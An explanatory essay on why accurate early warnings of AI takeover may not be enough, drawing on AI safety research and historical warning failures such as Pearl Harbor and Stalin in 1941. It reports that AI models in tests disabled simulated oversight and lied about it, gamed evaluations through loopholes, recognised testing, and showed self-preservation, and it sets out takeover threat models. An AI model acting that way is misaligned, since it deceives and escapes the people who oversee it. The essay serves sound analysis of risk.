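# Why an accurate early warning of AI takeover may not be enough

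## What the claim says, and four ways a response can fail

An early warning is a forecast of a threat that reaches the people in danger while they can still do something about it. Governments keep warning systems for floods and storms, and armies watch for invasion. Researchers have long warned of AI takeover, in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems might gain decisive power over human affairs against human wishes, and people could not take it back. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that worries about machines escaping human control go back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing. The report surveys the science and was written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

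A warning can be early and accurate and still protect nobody. David Malo, an adviser to the Hawaiian chiefs, wrote in an 1837 letter that large countries would devour his small one (translated in Punahou Bulletin's *Forming the Hawaiian State*). The United States annexed the islands in 1898. Malo gave no date, but an accurate warning here means one that is right about the source of a threat and its general course, though not always about its timing.

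The claim is that an accurate warning, even an early one, is rarely enough for a successful defence. The threatened people must also believe it, act together, have the means to stop the threat, and act in time. The claim is more than a truism because it means that a warning rarely brings about all four. The opposing view is that people who know what is coming will do the rest, because they have the most to lose. In *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* (2003), the geographer Jared Diamond quotes a version of this view from Joseph Tainter, who wrote a much-cited book on the collapse of complex societies. Tainter thought that administrators who saw their resource base deteriorating would surely take rational steps. Diamond replied that past societies had often failed to do so. If Tainter's expectation held for most threats, an accurate warning would nearly always be enough and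 the claim would be false.

The claim does not imply that warnings are useless. People who have not noticed a threat can defend themselves against it only by luck, so a warning can be necessary even if it is not sufficient. Disaster planners already think of forecasts this way. The United Nations disaster agency, UNDRR, defines an *early warning system* as having four linked parts: knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting, communication, and preparedness to respond. A failure in any one of them can make the whole system fail.

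The claim also doesn't imply that AI takeover is likely, because how well a defence would work is a separate question from how likely people are to need it. Suppose AI systems had a one in a hundred chance of taking over if nobody tried to prevent it. Even with a defence that always failed, the risk would still be one in a hundred.

### AI takeover and loss of control

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) describes takeover as AI systems themselves seizing power. This differs from two related worries, that a group of people might use AI to seize power over everyone else, or that the spread of AI might make the world too complicated for anyone to steer. Bales distinguishes three harms that could result from a takeover. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over what people do. In incapacitation, people lose the ability to build a decent life, with food, shelter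 and company. In disenfranchisement, humanity no longer has a say in where civilisation goes. Bales concludes that the most radical of these outcomes would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

Loss of control is a wider term than takeover. Bengio and colleagues use it to mean that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If a program copied itself onto machines around the world and nobody could remove it, that would count as loss of control even if the program governed no one.

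Official definitions of loss of control differ. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that this wording does not require the loss to be irreversible. They propose three degrees: deviation, which is easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which can be contained, but only with difficulty and at high cost; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction. Stix and colleagues argue that without an agreed definition, officials may raise the alarm over events that fall well short of loss of control, and may also overlook real early signs.

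Most accounts of how humans could lose control of AI begin with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals other than those its developers, users or society intended. A system does not have to be conscious to pursue goals. Bales calls a system goal-driven if it selects actions because they promote some outcome.

Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure, rather than by writing its goals into it directly. The measure is a stand-in for what they really want, and Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. Sometimes the measure is a poor stand-in. In one experiment, feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was correct, but no better at being correct. In other cases the system learns the wrong goal from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in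 the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Going there had earned the same rewards during training as getting the coin.

Missing a coin harms nobody, so the argument that AI could take over needs a further step, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, resisting changes to one's goals, and gaining resources, are useful for nearly any final aim. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an introduction from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares this to putting fuel in a car before driving to another city. A system with a long-term goal that people did not intend would therefore have reason to avoid correction, and a sufficiently capable one might behave well until people could no longer correct it.

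None of this requires hostility. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are most concerned about harm that a system causes as a by-product, for example by consuming resources that people need. They cite Stephen Hawking's comparison with someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without any ill will towards ants.

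Misalignment alone would not be enough for loss of control either. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions: the system must have the capabilities to undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity.

Critics dispute several of these steps. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates two ideas that earlier arguments tend to conflate. Power may help an agent achieve many different goals, but it does not follow that the agent will pursue power. For example, a person with scruples might occasionally bend them but still refuse to abandon them for a great gain. On the experimental evidence, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, call loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the strength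 of the evidence, not a probability.

Bales also guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, partly because he has doubts about the argument and partly because he expects people to act to reduce the risk. The second reason is a prediction that the warning will work, so anyone reassured by it needs some account of who will act and how.

Developers come first, because they decide what to train, how to test it and when to stop. Governments can require them to take care. Stix and colleagues cite California's Senate Bill 53, which includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers should identify, respond to and report. They also cite the European code, which requires companies to assess and mitigate that risk. But governments can also make matters worse. Rendall and colleagues expect leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests, and warn that a race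 between the United States and China could erode safety practices. The public has a less direct role. People vote for or against regulation, and as users and employers they help to decide how much access and permission AI systems receive.

### Four failures and a test to tell them apart

A response by all these parties can fail in four ways. In a perception failure, decision-makers do not believe the warning or do not understand what it implies. Rendall and colleagues think this is likely with superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), because policymakers with no concrete evidence or experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction.

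In a coordination failure, the threatened parties believe the warning but do not act together, though joint action would have worked. Diamond's example is a fishery without effective rules. Each fisherman reasons that someone else will catch any fish he leaves, and the stock collapses even though everyone can see it happening. Two AI developers could be in a similar position if each would prefer both to slow down but expects the other to carry on.

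A capacity failure occurs when the parties believe the warning and act together but lack the means to stop the threat. Montanans are well aware of leafy spurge, an invasive weed, and spend heavily to fight it. Diamond reports that its roots go down 20 feet and that the chemicals that control weeds of this kind can cost $800 a gallon. The AI equivalent would be a unanimous decision to switch off a system whose copies were running on machines that nobody could find.

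Finally, a timing failure is a response that would have worked earlier but comes too late. Rendall and colleagues believe that the only chance to stop a superintelligence determined to thwart people would be before it became superintelligent. If so, the same shutdown order, backed by the same authority, could work one year and fail the next.

Diamond's own scheme also has four stages at which a society can fail: anticipating a problem, perceiving it, trying to solve it, and solving it. An accurate warning means that somebody has already anticipated the problem, so the first stage doesn't apply. His last stage covers both problems that are too hard and efforts that start too late. It helps to separate these, because the first calls for more resources and the second for an earlier start.

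We can find out which failure occurred by supplying the missing element, holding everything else fixed, and asking whether the outcome changes. For example, Diamond describes how environmentalists in Tasmania urged the state government around March 2002 to exterminate 32 illegally released foxes before the breeding season, which they expected to begin around July. The government debated until about June and then committed a million dollars. Diamond did not yet know whether the effort had worked. If it failed, but would have succeeded had the government spent the same million dollars in March, the failure was one of timing.

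One weakness of the test is that nobody observes the imagined case. It also may not give a single answer. Suppose ten million dollars in June would have worked as well as one million in March. Either more money or more time would then have changed the outcome, so the case is both a capacity failure and a timing failure.

The test can also miss failures that overlap. Suppose two small states do not ally against an invader, and would have lacked the weapons to win even as allies. Supplying only the alliance or only the weapons would not change the result, so someone who checked one element at a time would conclude that neither was missing. The remedy is to supply elements in combination and look for the smallest set that changes the result.

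These failures often overlap because one often causes another. Officials who take years to believe a warning use up the time available to act on it, and parties that do not act together cannot pool their resources.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of people believing a warning about some threat is 0.9. If they believe it, the chance that they combine against the threat is 0.3. If they combine, the chance that they have the means to stop it is 0.5, and if they have the means, the chance that they act in time is 0.4. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so the chance of a successful response is the product of the four, or 0.054.

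| Invented case | Believe | Combine | Have the means | In time | Successful response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.054 |
| Belief becomes certain | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| Chance of combining doubles | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.108 |
| Clearer warning also helps people combine | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0855 |
| Waiting for proof costs time | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.045 |

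Making belief certain raises the chance of success only to 0.06, while doubling the chance of combining raises it to 0.108. Making any step certain divides the chance of success by that step's old chance. This would be a gain of about 11 per cent for belief and a more than threefold increase, to 0.18, for combining. Persuading the last doubters is a poor use of effort when most decision-makers already believe the warning and something else is holding them back. If belief were at 0.1 instead of 0.9, persuading doubters would be the better use of effort.

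The calculation misleads if the four numbers are treated as independent, because changing one can raise or lower the others. Suppose people wait for conclusive evidence, which makes belief certain but lowers the chance of being in time from 0.4 to 0.3. The result falls to 0.045. Bengio and colleagues describe a real version of this trade-off, the "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

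A clearer warning may also make it easier to combine. In the fourth row of the table, the clearer warning raises belief only slightly, to 0.95, but it raises the chance of combining to 0.45, and the result rises to 0.0855. About nine-tenths of that gain comes from the higher chance of combining.

Research on climate agreements gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Analysts usually treat climate negotiations as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each country gains by continuing to pollute no matter what the others do. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) reports experiments in which fear of crossing a dangerous threshold turned the problem into a coordination game, where each party does best by contributing as long as the others do too. The parties were then almost certain to act together to avoid the threshold.

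That result depends on people knowing roughly where the threshold lies. A later experiment, reported in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, found that large uncertainty about its location undermined cooperation when nothing reduced that uncertainty. A warning that everyone believes may therefore do little to get people to cooperate if it doesn't show how close the danger is. Warnings about AI currently have this limitation. Bengio and colleagues find it difficult to say at what point the chance of a model undermining human control would be high enough to justify mandatory measures.

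## Why decision-makers may not believe an accurate warning

A warning usually passes through several people before it reaches anyone who could act on it. Somebody must observe an event, work out what it means and report it to a person with authority, who must then believe the report and make a decision. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) describes a similar chain from the defence scholar Thomas Mahnken and notes that errors can enter at several points.

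### From an event to a decision

Attackers try to stop the first step by hiding. Before Japan attacked the American naval base at Pearl Harbor in December 1941, its fleet crossed the Pacific in radio silence while stations on land sent false radio traffic. An American intelligence officer noticed that the Japanese aircraft carriers weren't sending signals and assumed they were still in home waters.

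Analysts can also see the right events and misread them. Copple describes how Israeli intelligence expected Egypt to start any war by bombing Israel's airfields, as Egyptian doctrine required, and so watched Egypt's airfields for preparations. But Egypt's commanders had concluded they would lose too many aircraft in such an attack, so in October 1973 they sent ground forces across the Suez Canal instead. The Israelis were used to seeing troops near the canal because Egypt had held exercises there every year.

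Even a correct analysis can fail to reach the people who need it. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) describes one such case. American intelligence agencies knew in 2015 that Russian hackers had broken into the computers of the Democratic National Committee, the Democratic Party's governing body. When an FBI agent called the committee, the switchboard transferred him to a general help desk. An employee who later spoke to him doubted that he was from the FBI and wrote a memo that alarmed nobody. The committee did not begin to cooperate fully until June 2016, and WikiLeaks published 20,000 emails the following month.

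Decision-makers may receive an accurate warning and still not believe it. In 2013 the foreign ministers of Poland and Sweden repeatedly warned their European Union colleagues that Russia would go further in Ukraine. Many of those colleagues considered both men hawks on Russia and discounted what they said. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014.

Finally, leaders may believe a warning but fail to decide how to respond. President Obama's officials accepted that Russia was interfering in the 2016 election and warned Moscow to stop, but a Senate committee later described them as frozen, debating options without really choosing one.

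Every step also takes time. Ikani cites the political scientist James Wirtz, who argued that after a certain point a warning becomes less and less useful, even if it reaches the right people, because defenders need time to mobilise.

### Noise, leaders and the warning–response gap

The best-known account of the early steps is the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She distinguished signals, the evidence that pointed to the coming attack, from noise, the much larger mass of evidence that pointed elsewhere. According to Stanford University Press's summary, several agencies held parts of the evidence, but bureaucracy slowed some of them and secrecy rules silenced others. Other evidence suggested that Japan would strike southward or into Siberia. The signals are easy to pick out afterwards because everyone knows which evidence mattered.

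More data would not have been enough, because people also have to consider the attack possible. Copple reports that in December 1940 an American admiral in Hawaii told his superiors that Japan's first attack would probably be an air strike on Pearl Harbor. But American planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win, according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*. The economist Thomas Schelling called this sort of problem "a poverty of expectations" in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book.

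Better analysts and fewer barriers between agencies ought to help with these problems, but Richard Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that they would never abolish surprise. His reasons were that the evidence is ambiguous, analysts are ambivalent about it, and reforms made after one disaster fade before the next. In Israel, for example, an official commission recommended more room for dissenting views in intelligence analysis after the 1973 war. Fifty years later, Copple writes, Israeli intelligence officers dismissed Hamas's attack plan as "totally imaginative" more than a year before Hamas carried it out.

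Betts blamed major failures mostly on the psychology of leaders, not on analysts who missed something. The Israeli cases fit this part of the argument less well, because intelligence officers misjudged the evidence in both.

Research on preventing civil wars and atrocities has examined warnings that reach policymakers but lead to little action. *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (George and Holl, 1997) gave an early account of what scholars now call the warning–response gap, the tendency of policymakers not to take early warnings seriously or act on them. The gap persists even though forecasting tools have improved a great deal since then. *Warning Without Response*, by Monnier, Benett and colleagues, finds that governments and donors typically ask for more data and more certainty, and often do not acknowledge a threat until violence visibly affects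 work already under way. It attributes the gap mainly to poor incentives and a low tolerance for risk, rather than to weak evidence. It adds that sometimes the problem is practical, because nobody is in place to respond quickly. A more persuasive warning would not help in those cases, because what is missing is the capacity to respond.

### Degrees of success

Ikani objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures, because a single verdict can hide where the process broke down and so lead to blame or reform in the wrong place. Ikani instead gives each case separate grades for the analysis of the threat, the communication of the warning, and its reception by decision-makers, using a five-grade scale from full success to complete failure.

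| Case in Ikani's study | Analysis | Communication | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| Annexation of Crimea (European Union) | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

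The British case shows that a warning can be partly right and still mislead. British planners had ranked a pandemic among the country's top risks for years, but they expected influenza. They rated its possible impact at five out of five, and that of newly identified infectious diseases at three. Covid-19 is contagious for longer than influenza and spreads more from people without symptoms, so the plans suited it badly.

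Ikani also counts the American warnings before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 as a success within the US government, because President Biden's administration received them in time, understood them and accepted them. Russia still invaded, which shows that a warning can fully meet this standard even when the defence fails, so the two need to be assessed separately.

The scale is less useful for explaining why leaders did not respond, because its lowest grade for reception covers leaders who do not understand the warning, leaders who have no options, and leaders who cannot agree. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

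### The warnings Stalin received in 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, less than two years after the two countries signed a non-aggression pact. Steury (2006), reviewing David Murphy's book *What Stalin Knew*, cites a count of 87 separate, credible warnings that Stalin had received.

Some of the warnings that Germany would attack the Soviet Union in 1941 came from well-placed spies. *Offense, Defence or the Worst of Both Worlds* (Hill, 2010) describes two in Berlin, one at air force headquarters and one in the economics ministry. By the end of April both had reported that Germany had firmly decided to attack, though neither could give a date. The British passed on intelligence about German tank divisions moving towards southern Poland. German reconnaissance aircraft kept crossing the border. On 20 March the head of Soviet military intelligence, Filipp Golikov, had suggested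 treating talk of a war that spring as British or German disinformation, but by 5 May even he was reporting at least 103 German divisions massed against the Soviet Union.

Stalin discounted these reports partly because he was convinced that Hitler would finish the war with Britain first, and the Germans worked to keep him convinced. Murphy's book reprints two letters of uncertain authenticity in which Hitler assures Stalin that German troops have moved east to escape British bombing. The warnings also gave different dates for the attack. In the interview *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, the historian Kirill Anderson says that Stalin preferred the reports that predicted a later war. A week before the invasion, Stalin received a report that it would come on 21 or 22 June, and wrote on it that the agent was a "disinformer".

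Stalin's officials had little reason to argue with him. Golikov's predecessor, Ivan Proskurov, had insisted on telling him the truth, and the regime shot Proskurov in October 1941. Golikov suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin's views, and his career prospered.

Stalin did see a threat from Germany. Hill shows that he moved troops west that spring and approved a partial mobilisation under cover of "large-scale wargames". In May his generals drew up a plan to strike the German forces first. The Soviet leadership expected war with Germany but hoped to delay it, and according to his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin thought his army would not be a match for the Germans until 1943. But he refused to believe that the attack was imminent. *Soviet Intelligence in World War II*, from the Espionage History Archive (2015), contains the memoir of an intelligence general who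 answered an urgent call at five on the morning of the invasion and left home certain that what he had discussed with Stalin had happened. Mallinson (2021) writes that Stalin first took the invasion for sabre-rattling by German generals and let hours pass before ordering an all-out defence.

Within days the Germans had destroyed most of the Soviet air force and mechanised troops. If Stalin had believed the June date a few weeks earlier, his commanders could have dispersed their aircraft and put their units on alert, and would probably have lost less. But believing the warning would not have solved every problem. Soviet plans assigned 6.5 million men to the western region, but only about 2.9 million were there when the Germans attacked. The general staff had also assumed that border fighting would go on for a period before the main armies met.

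The Soviet Union survived this mistake because it could still fight. Hill credits its recovery to improvements in the army and to superior mobilisation of resources, which owed much to prewar planning. German misjudgement also helped. Hitler told the Finnish leader Carl Gustav Mannerheim in 1942 that if anyone had said a country could start a war with 35,000 tanks, he would have called them crazy.

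The harm from a perception failure therefore depends on whether the threatened party can recover from the first blow. The Soviet Union did recover, after an enormous loss of life. AI takeover would by definition allow no recovery, so anyone who disbelieved the warning would have to learn from a smaller incident beforehand that they were wrong.

### When it is reasonable to doubt a warning

Some of Stalin's doubts were sensible. Churchill had an obvious interest in drawing the Soviet Union into the war, and Steury agrees that Stalin had no particular reason to trust him. But Stalin also had his own agents in Berlin, who did not share Churchill's motive. Similarly, in 2022, French and German officials dismissed American warnings about Ukraine partly because American intelligence had been so wrong about Iraq two decades earlier. A source with an ulterior motive or a poor record deserves less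 weight, but its warning may still be true.

Precautions can themselves be dangerous. Molotov said after the war that if the Soviet leaders had heeded their intelligence and given Hitler "the slightest excuse", he would have attacked earlier. Molotov was defending his own record, but the worry was real at the time, and Soviet forces let German aircraft fly deep into their territory to avoid a provocation. Israeli leaders similarly feared in 1973 that calling up their reserves might encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war, and they thought it would also damage Israel's economy.

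The most general reason for doubt is that serious threats are rare, so most alarms are false even when the warning system is good. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that an enemy attacks in one month out of a hundred, and that an alarm sounds before 90% of attacks but also in 10% of the months without one. Over 1,000 months there would be ten attacks, nine of them preceded by an alarm, and 99 false alarms. Only one alarm in twelve would be correct. A leader who ignored every alarm would therefore be right eleven times out of twelve, but would be unprepared for all ten attacks.

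Analysts could wait for stronger evidence before they sound the alarm. Suppose that waiting cut false alarms to one quiet month in a hundred, but half of the attacks then came without warning. About one alarm in three would be right. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models this choice between alerting a leader now and waiting to learn more, using Pearl Harbor as its case.

False alarms also make people less likely to believe the next warning. Earlier alerts had made America less vigilant before Pearl Harbor, and Ikani finds the same "cry-wolf syndrome" in Europe before the annexation of Crimea. A successful warning can add to the problem, because it looks false if it prompts a defence that deters the attack.

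### Disbelief and unwillingness to pay

Believing a warning is different from deciding to act on it. In the first invented example, each alarm has a one in twelve chance of being right, so a precaution that would prevent all the damage is worth taking if it costs less than a twelfth of what the damage would. A leader who thinks the alarm is probably false may therefore still have good reason to respond, while one who is sure the threat is real may decide that the response costs too much.

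Doubting a warning and believing it but not acting can look alike from outside, since nothing happens in either case. One clue is whether people take precautions that have almost no downside. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when Russia invaded in 2022, and had a difficult journey home overland. He could have left earlier if he had believed the American warnings, so his doubt was probably sincere. This clue is less helpful for Stalin, because he thought that even simple precautions might provoke Hitler.

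Decision-makers may also be reluctant to believe a warning if believing it would oblige them to consider giving up something valuable. Ikani reports that Italy, Germany, Greece and Cyprus long resisted warnings about Russia's intentions in Ukraine because of their ties to Russia, particularly in energy.

Sincere doubters may respond to better evidence or to a messenger they trust. People who believe the warning but are unwilling to bear the burden of responding need a less demanding response, or others to share the burden. If each would act provided the others did, they have a coordination problem. If they wait until they are certain, they may have a timing problem. Schelling observed that people tend not to act until they are certain the crisis has come, and that by then they have usually missed their chance (reproduced in SKMurphy, *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). Copple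 therefore advises military planners to prepare responses that they can begin while a warning is still ambiguous. They will respond to some false alarms, so this works best with measures that require few resources, are easy to reverse and are unlikely to alarm the other side.

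## AI warnings, expert disagreement and warning shots

Unlike Stalin's informants, who disagreed about when Germany would attack, AI experts disagree about whether there is a serious danger at all. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A minister who asks experts about AI takeover will therefore hear several answers and can choose the most convenient.

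### What experts and the public believe

Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to uncertainty about how capable AI will become, how it will tend to behave, and where people will deploy it. Their assessment of AI systems in February 2026, when the report came out, was fairly reassuring. In laboratory tests, models had disabled simulated oversight and made false statements about it, but they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. AI agents, which carry out many steps on a computer by themselves, lost track of long tasks. Bengio and colleagues added that the length of task agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By July, agents at OpenAI were keeping joint projects going for days without permission.

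Evidence that goes out of date this quickly makes the evidence dilemma worse. Testing may not resolve it, because models now regularly recognise when someone is testing them, and they find loopholes that earn a good score without doing the task. A dangerous capability could therefore go unnoticed until the model is in use. But a government that acts early, for example by keeping AI out of power grids and hospitals, gives up whatever good AI would have done there.

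One partial solution is an "if–then" commitment, in which a developer says in advance what it will do if a test shows a particular dangerous capability. People then don't need to agree now on how likely the danger is, but they still have to agree on the test and on the result that would trigger a response. Bengio and colleagues also warn that capabilities may combine in ways that make it hard to tell when a model has reached that threshold.

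Uuk and colleagues made the first structured attempt to grade the experimental evidence. They examined what 19 studies showed about eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three of the researchers separately judged whether each experiment measured what it was meant to and covered the whole property, and whether its result would hold outside the laboratory.

| Property | Verdict |
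|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (scoring well through loopholes) | Weakly plausible |
| Agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself to other machines) | Speculative |
| Situational awareness (using information about itself and its circumstances) | Weakly implausible |

The last verdict nearly contradicts Bengio and colleagues, who say that leading models are starting to show situational awareness reliably. Uuk and colleagues doubt that the experiments can tell self-knowledge from memorised facts, but they acknowledge that more generous scoring could have moved the verdict to "weakly plausible". Both reviews were careful, and they disagree about one of the more measurable parts of the problem.

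None of the 19 studies scored highly on whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. Perhaps no study of the most dangerous properties ever will, since a responsible researcher would not release a system onto the internet to find out whether it spreads. Anyone who insists on firm evidence of such a property may be asking for an experiment that nobody should run. The review covers only models available up to mid-2025, so it may understate the risk from newer ones. It may also overstate the risk, because the authors chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than null ones. They recommend continued investment in better tests rather than dismissal or alarm.

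Surveys suggest that many AI researchers take the warning seriously without expecting it to come true. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. About two-thirds thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

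The public is more worried about AI in general than experts are. In 2024 surveys that the Pew Research Center published in 2025, 51 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 15 per cent of AI experts. These figures do not measure belief in AI takeover, since people may be concerned about their jobs or false information. Majorities of both groups worried that government regulation would not go far enough.

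### Could any event settle the matter?

Many people who doubt the warning, or who believe it but find the public indifferent, expect an alarming incident to change minds eventually. In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this expectation was mistaken. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly anything a person can.

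Yudkowsky started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when they were with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky inferred that a fire alarm does more than provide evidence of a fire, since smoke is often better evidence. The alarm also lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving.

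Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" argues that AGI will have no equivalent of a fire alarm, a signal that makes it socially acceptable to react to a danger. This is because experts can badly misjudge how close an invention is, even when they are about to make it themselves. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. If even the inventors may not know, outsiders have no agreed point at which it becomes acceptable to worry.

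In her reply, *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace questioned whether fear of embarrassment explained the smoke experiment, since people may have taken the calm of others as evidence that nothing was wrong. She also pointed out that people often ignore real fire alarms and often respond to ambiguous dangers without one. She thought many smaller things can make it easier to voice a worry, so the lack of a single alarm matters less than Yudkowsky supposed. Later events partly support her. In 2023, without a disaster to prompt them, hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their signatures made the worry respectable, although the companies went on building more capable systems.

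In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the essayist Gwern argues that calling an event a warning shot is a conclusion rather than an observation. By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so observers can always call it a minor bug. Gwern's example is Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot persona that threatened some users in 2023. It had no means of carrying out the threats. Microsoft patched the behaviour, and Sydney became a running joke.

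A near miss can even reassure people. Someone who hears how often the Cold War nearly turned nuclear may decide that nuclear war was never going to happen, because it didn't. Gwern sees the same reasoning behind many industrial accidents. Workers notice a fault, nothing bad follows, and they start treating it as normal, until it combines with other faults and the plant blows up.

Gwern adds that "I will worry when there is a warning shot" is circular if a warning shot just means an event that makes the speaker worry. People can avoid this by naming the event in advance. If a sceptic writes down that a specific behaviour by an AI system would double their estimate of the danger, they can't so easily dismiss it as a minor bug when it happens.

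*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a somewhat dated 2024 study from the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mostly people with an excellent record of forecasting other events, put it at 0.12 per cent. The participants then looked for questions that could be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point.

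That figure is an average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely the participants thought each was, so a single dramatic answer could have moved them more. Even so, it gives little hope that an event in the next few years will bring the two sides together. The second study, *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI experts and three expert forecasters and drew up 75 questions about events that would change their estimates of AI risk. Eight forecasters then estimated how much the answers would change their own estimates. Answers due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as answers to popular AI questions on forecasting websites. So people can work out in advance which events ought to matter, but both studies' samples are too small to show how governments or the public would react.

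### When people draw the wrong lesson

An incident may persuade everyone that AI is dangerous and still lead them to build more of it. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy takeover attempt that people could stop. Any disaster that serves as a warning must therefore come from a much weaker system, and people will blame the disaster on that weakness. If a terrorist tricked a chatbot into helping to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might reply that a cleverer chatbot would have seen through the trick, or that the world now needs better AI to defend itself against pandemics.

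Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a big enough shock would make people act sensibly. Before Covid-19, biosecurity experts had worried about laboratories that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Nobody has established whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a small chance of this should have ended the riskiest research. Most of that research was still going on around the world in August 2025.

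Yet they acknowledge that a shock can produce a drastic response if somebody has one ready. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials had already wanted to. This precedent is uncomfortable for anyone who wants sensible AI policy, because it suggests that what governments do after a disaster depends more on which plans already have supporters than on what caused the disaster.

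### Eight conditions for a useful warning shot

For an incident to lead people to restrain AI in time, at least eight things have to be true of it.

- **Likely:** the incident has a good chance of happening at all.
- **Timely:** it happens before the response window closes.
- **Visceral:** it makes a strong impression, as deaths or empty petrol stations do.
- **Sudden:** it happens quickly enough that people do not get used to it.
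- **Unexpected:** it surprises the people whose minds need to change, since an event they had already predicted gives them no reason to think again.
- **Attributed to AI:** people believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
- **Causing backlash:** it turns people against further AI development.
- **Response available:** a workable policy already exists, with advocates who are in a position to promote it.

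The first seven conditions help distinguish one kind of incident from another, but the eighth helps little because it depends mostly on how well people have prepared.

A pandemic started with the help of AI would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but people probably couldn't attribute it to AI. Scientists still disagree about where Covid-19 came from, and to prove that AI had helped design a virus they would need records of the attacker's conversations with a chatbot. The company might not have kept those records or might prefer to hide them, and a careful attacker would use a model that no company monitors. A backlash against AI is also doubtful, because doctors would be using AI to fight the disease. A severe pandemic could also occupy governments for years while AI development continued, so the warning might not be timely.

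Military uses of AI are the least likely to provoke a backlash. Officers who see that AI helps them find targets several times faster want more of it, and they want it sooner if a rival has a better system. Much of this work is also secret and arrives gradually. Defence officials would be impressed by drone software that let one aircraft defeat ten others, but would most likely respond by buying it. Pictures of armed robots facing a crowd would affect the public more. But people have had years to get used to drones hunting soldiers in Ukraine, and they might blame the police force or the manufacturer rather than the companies that develop advanced AI. An army can also present its robots as a way of saving its own soldiers' lives.

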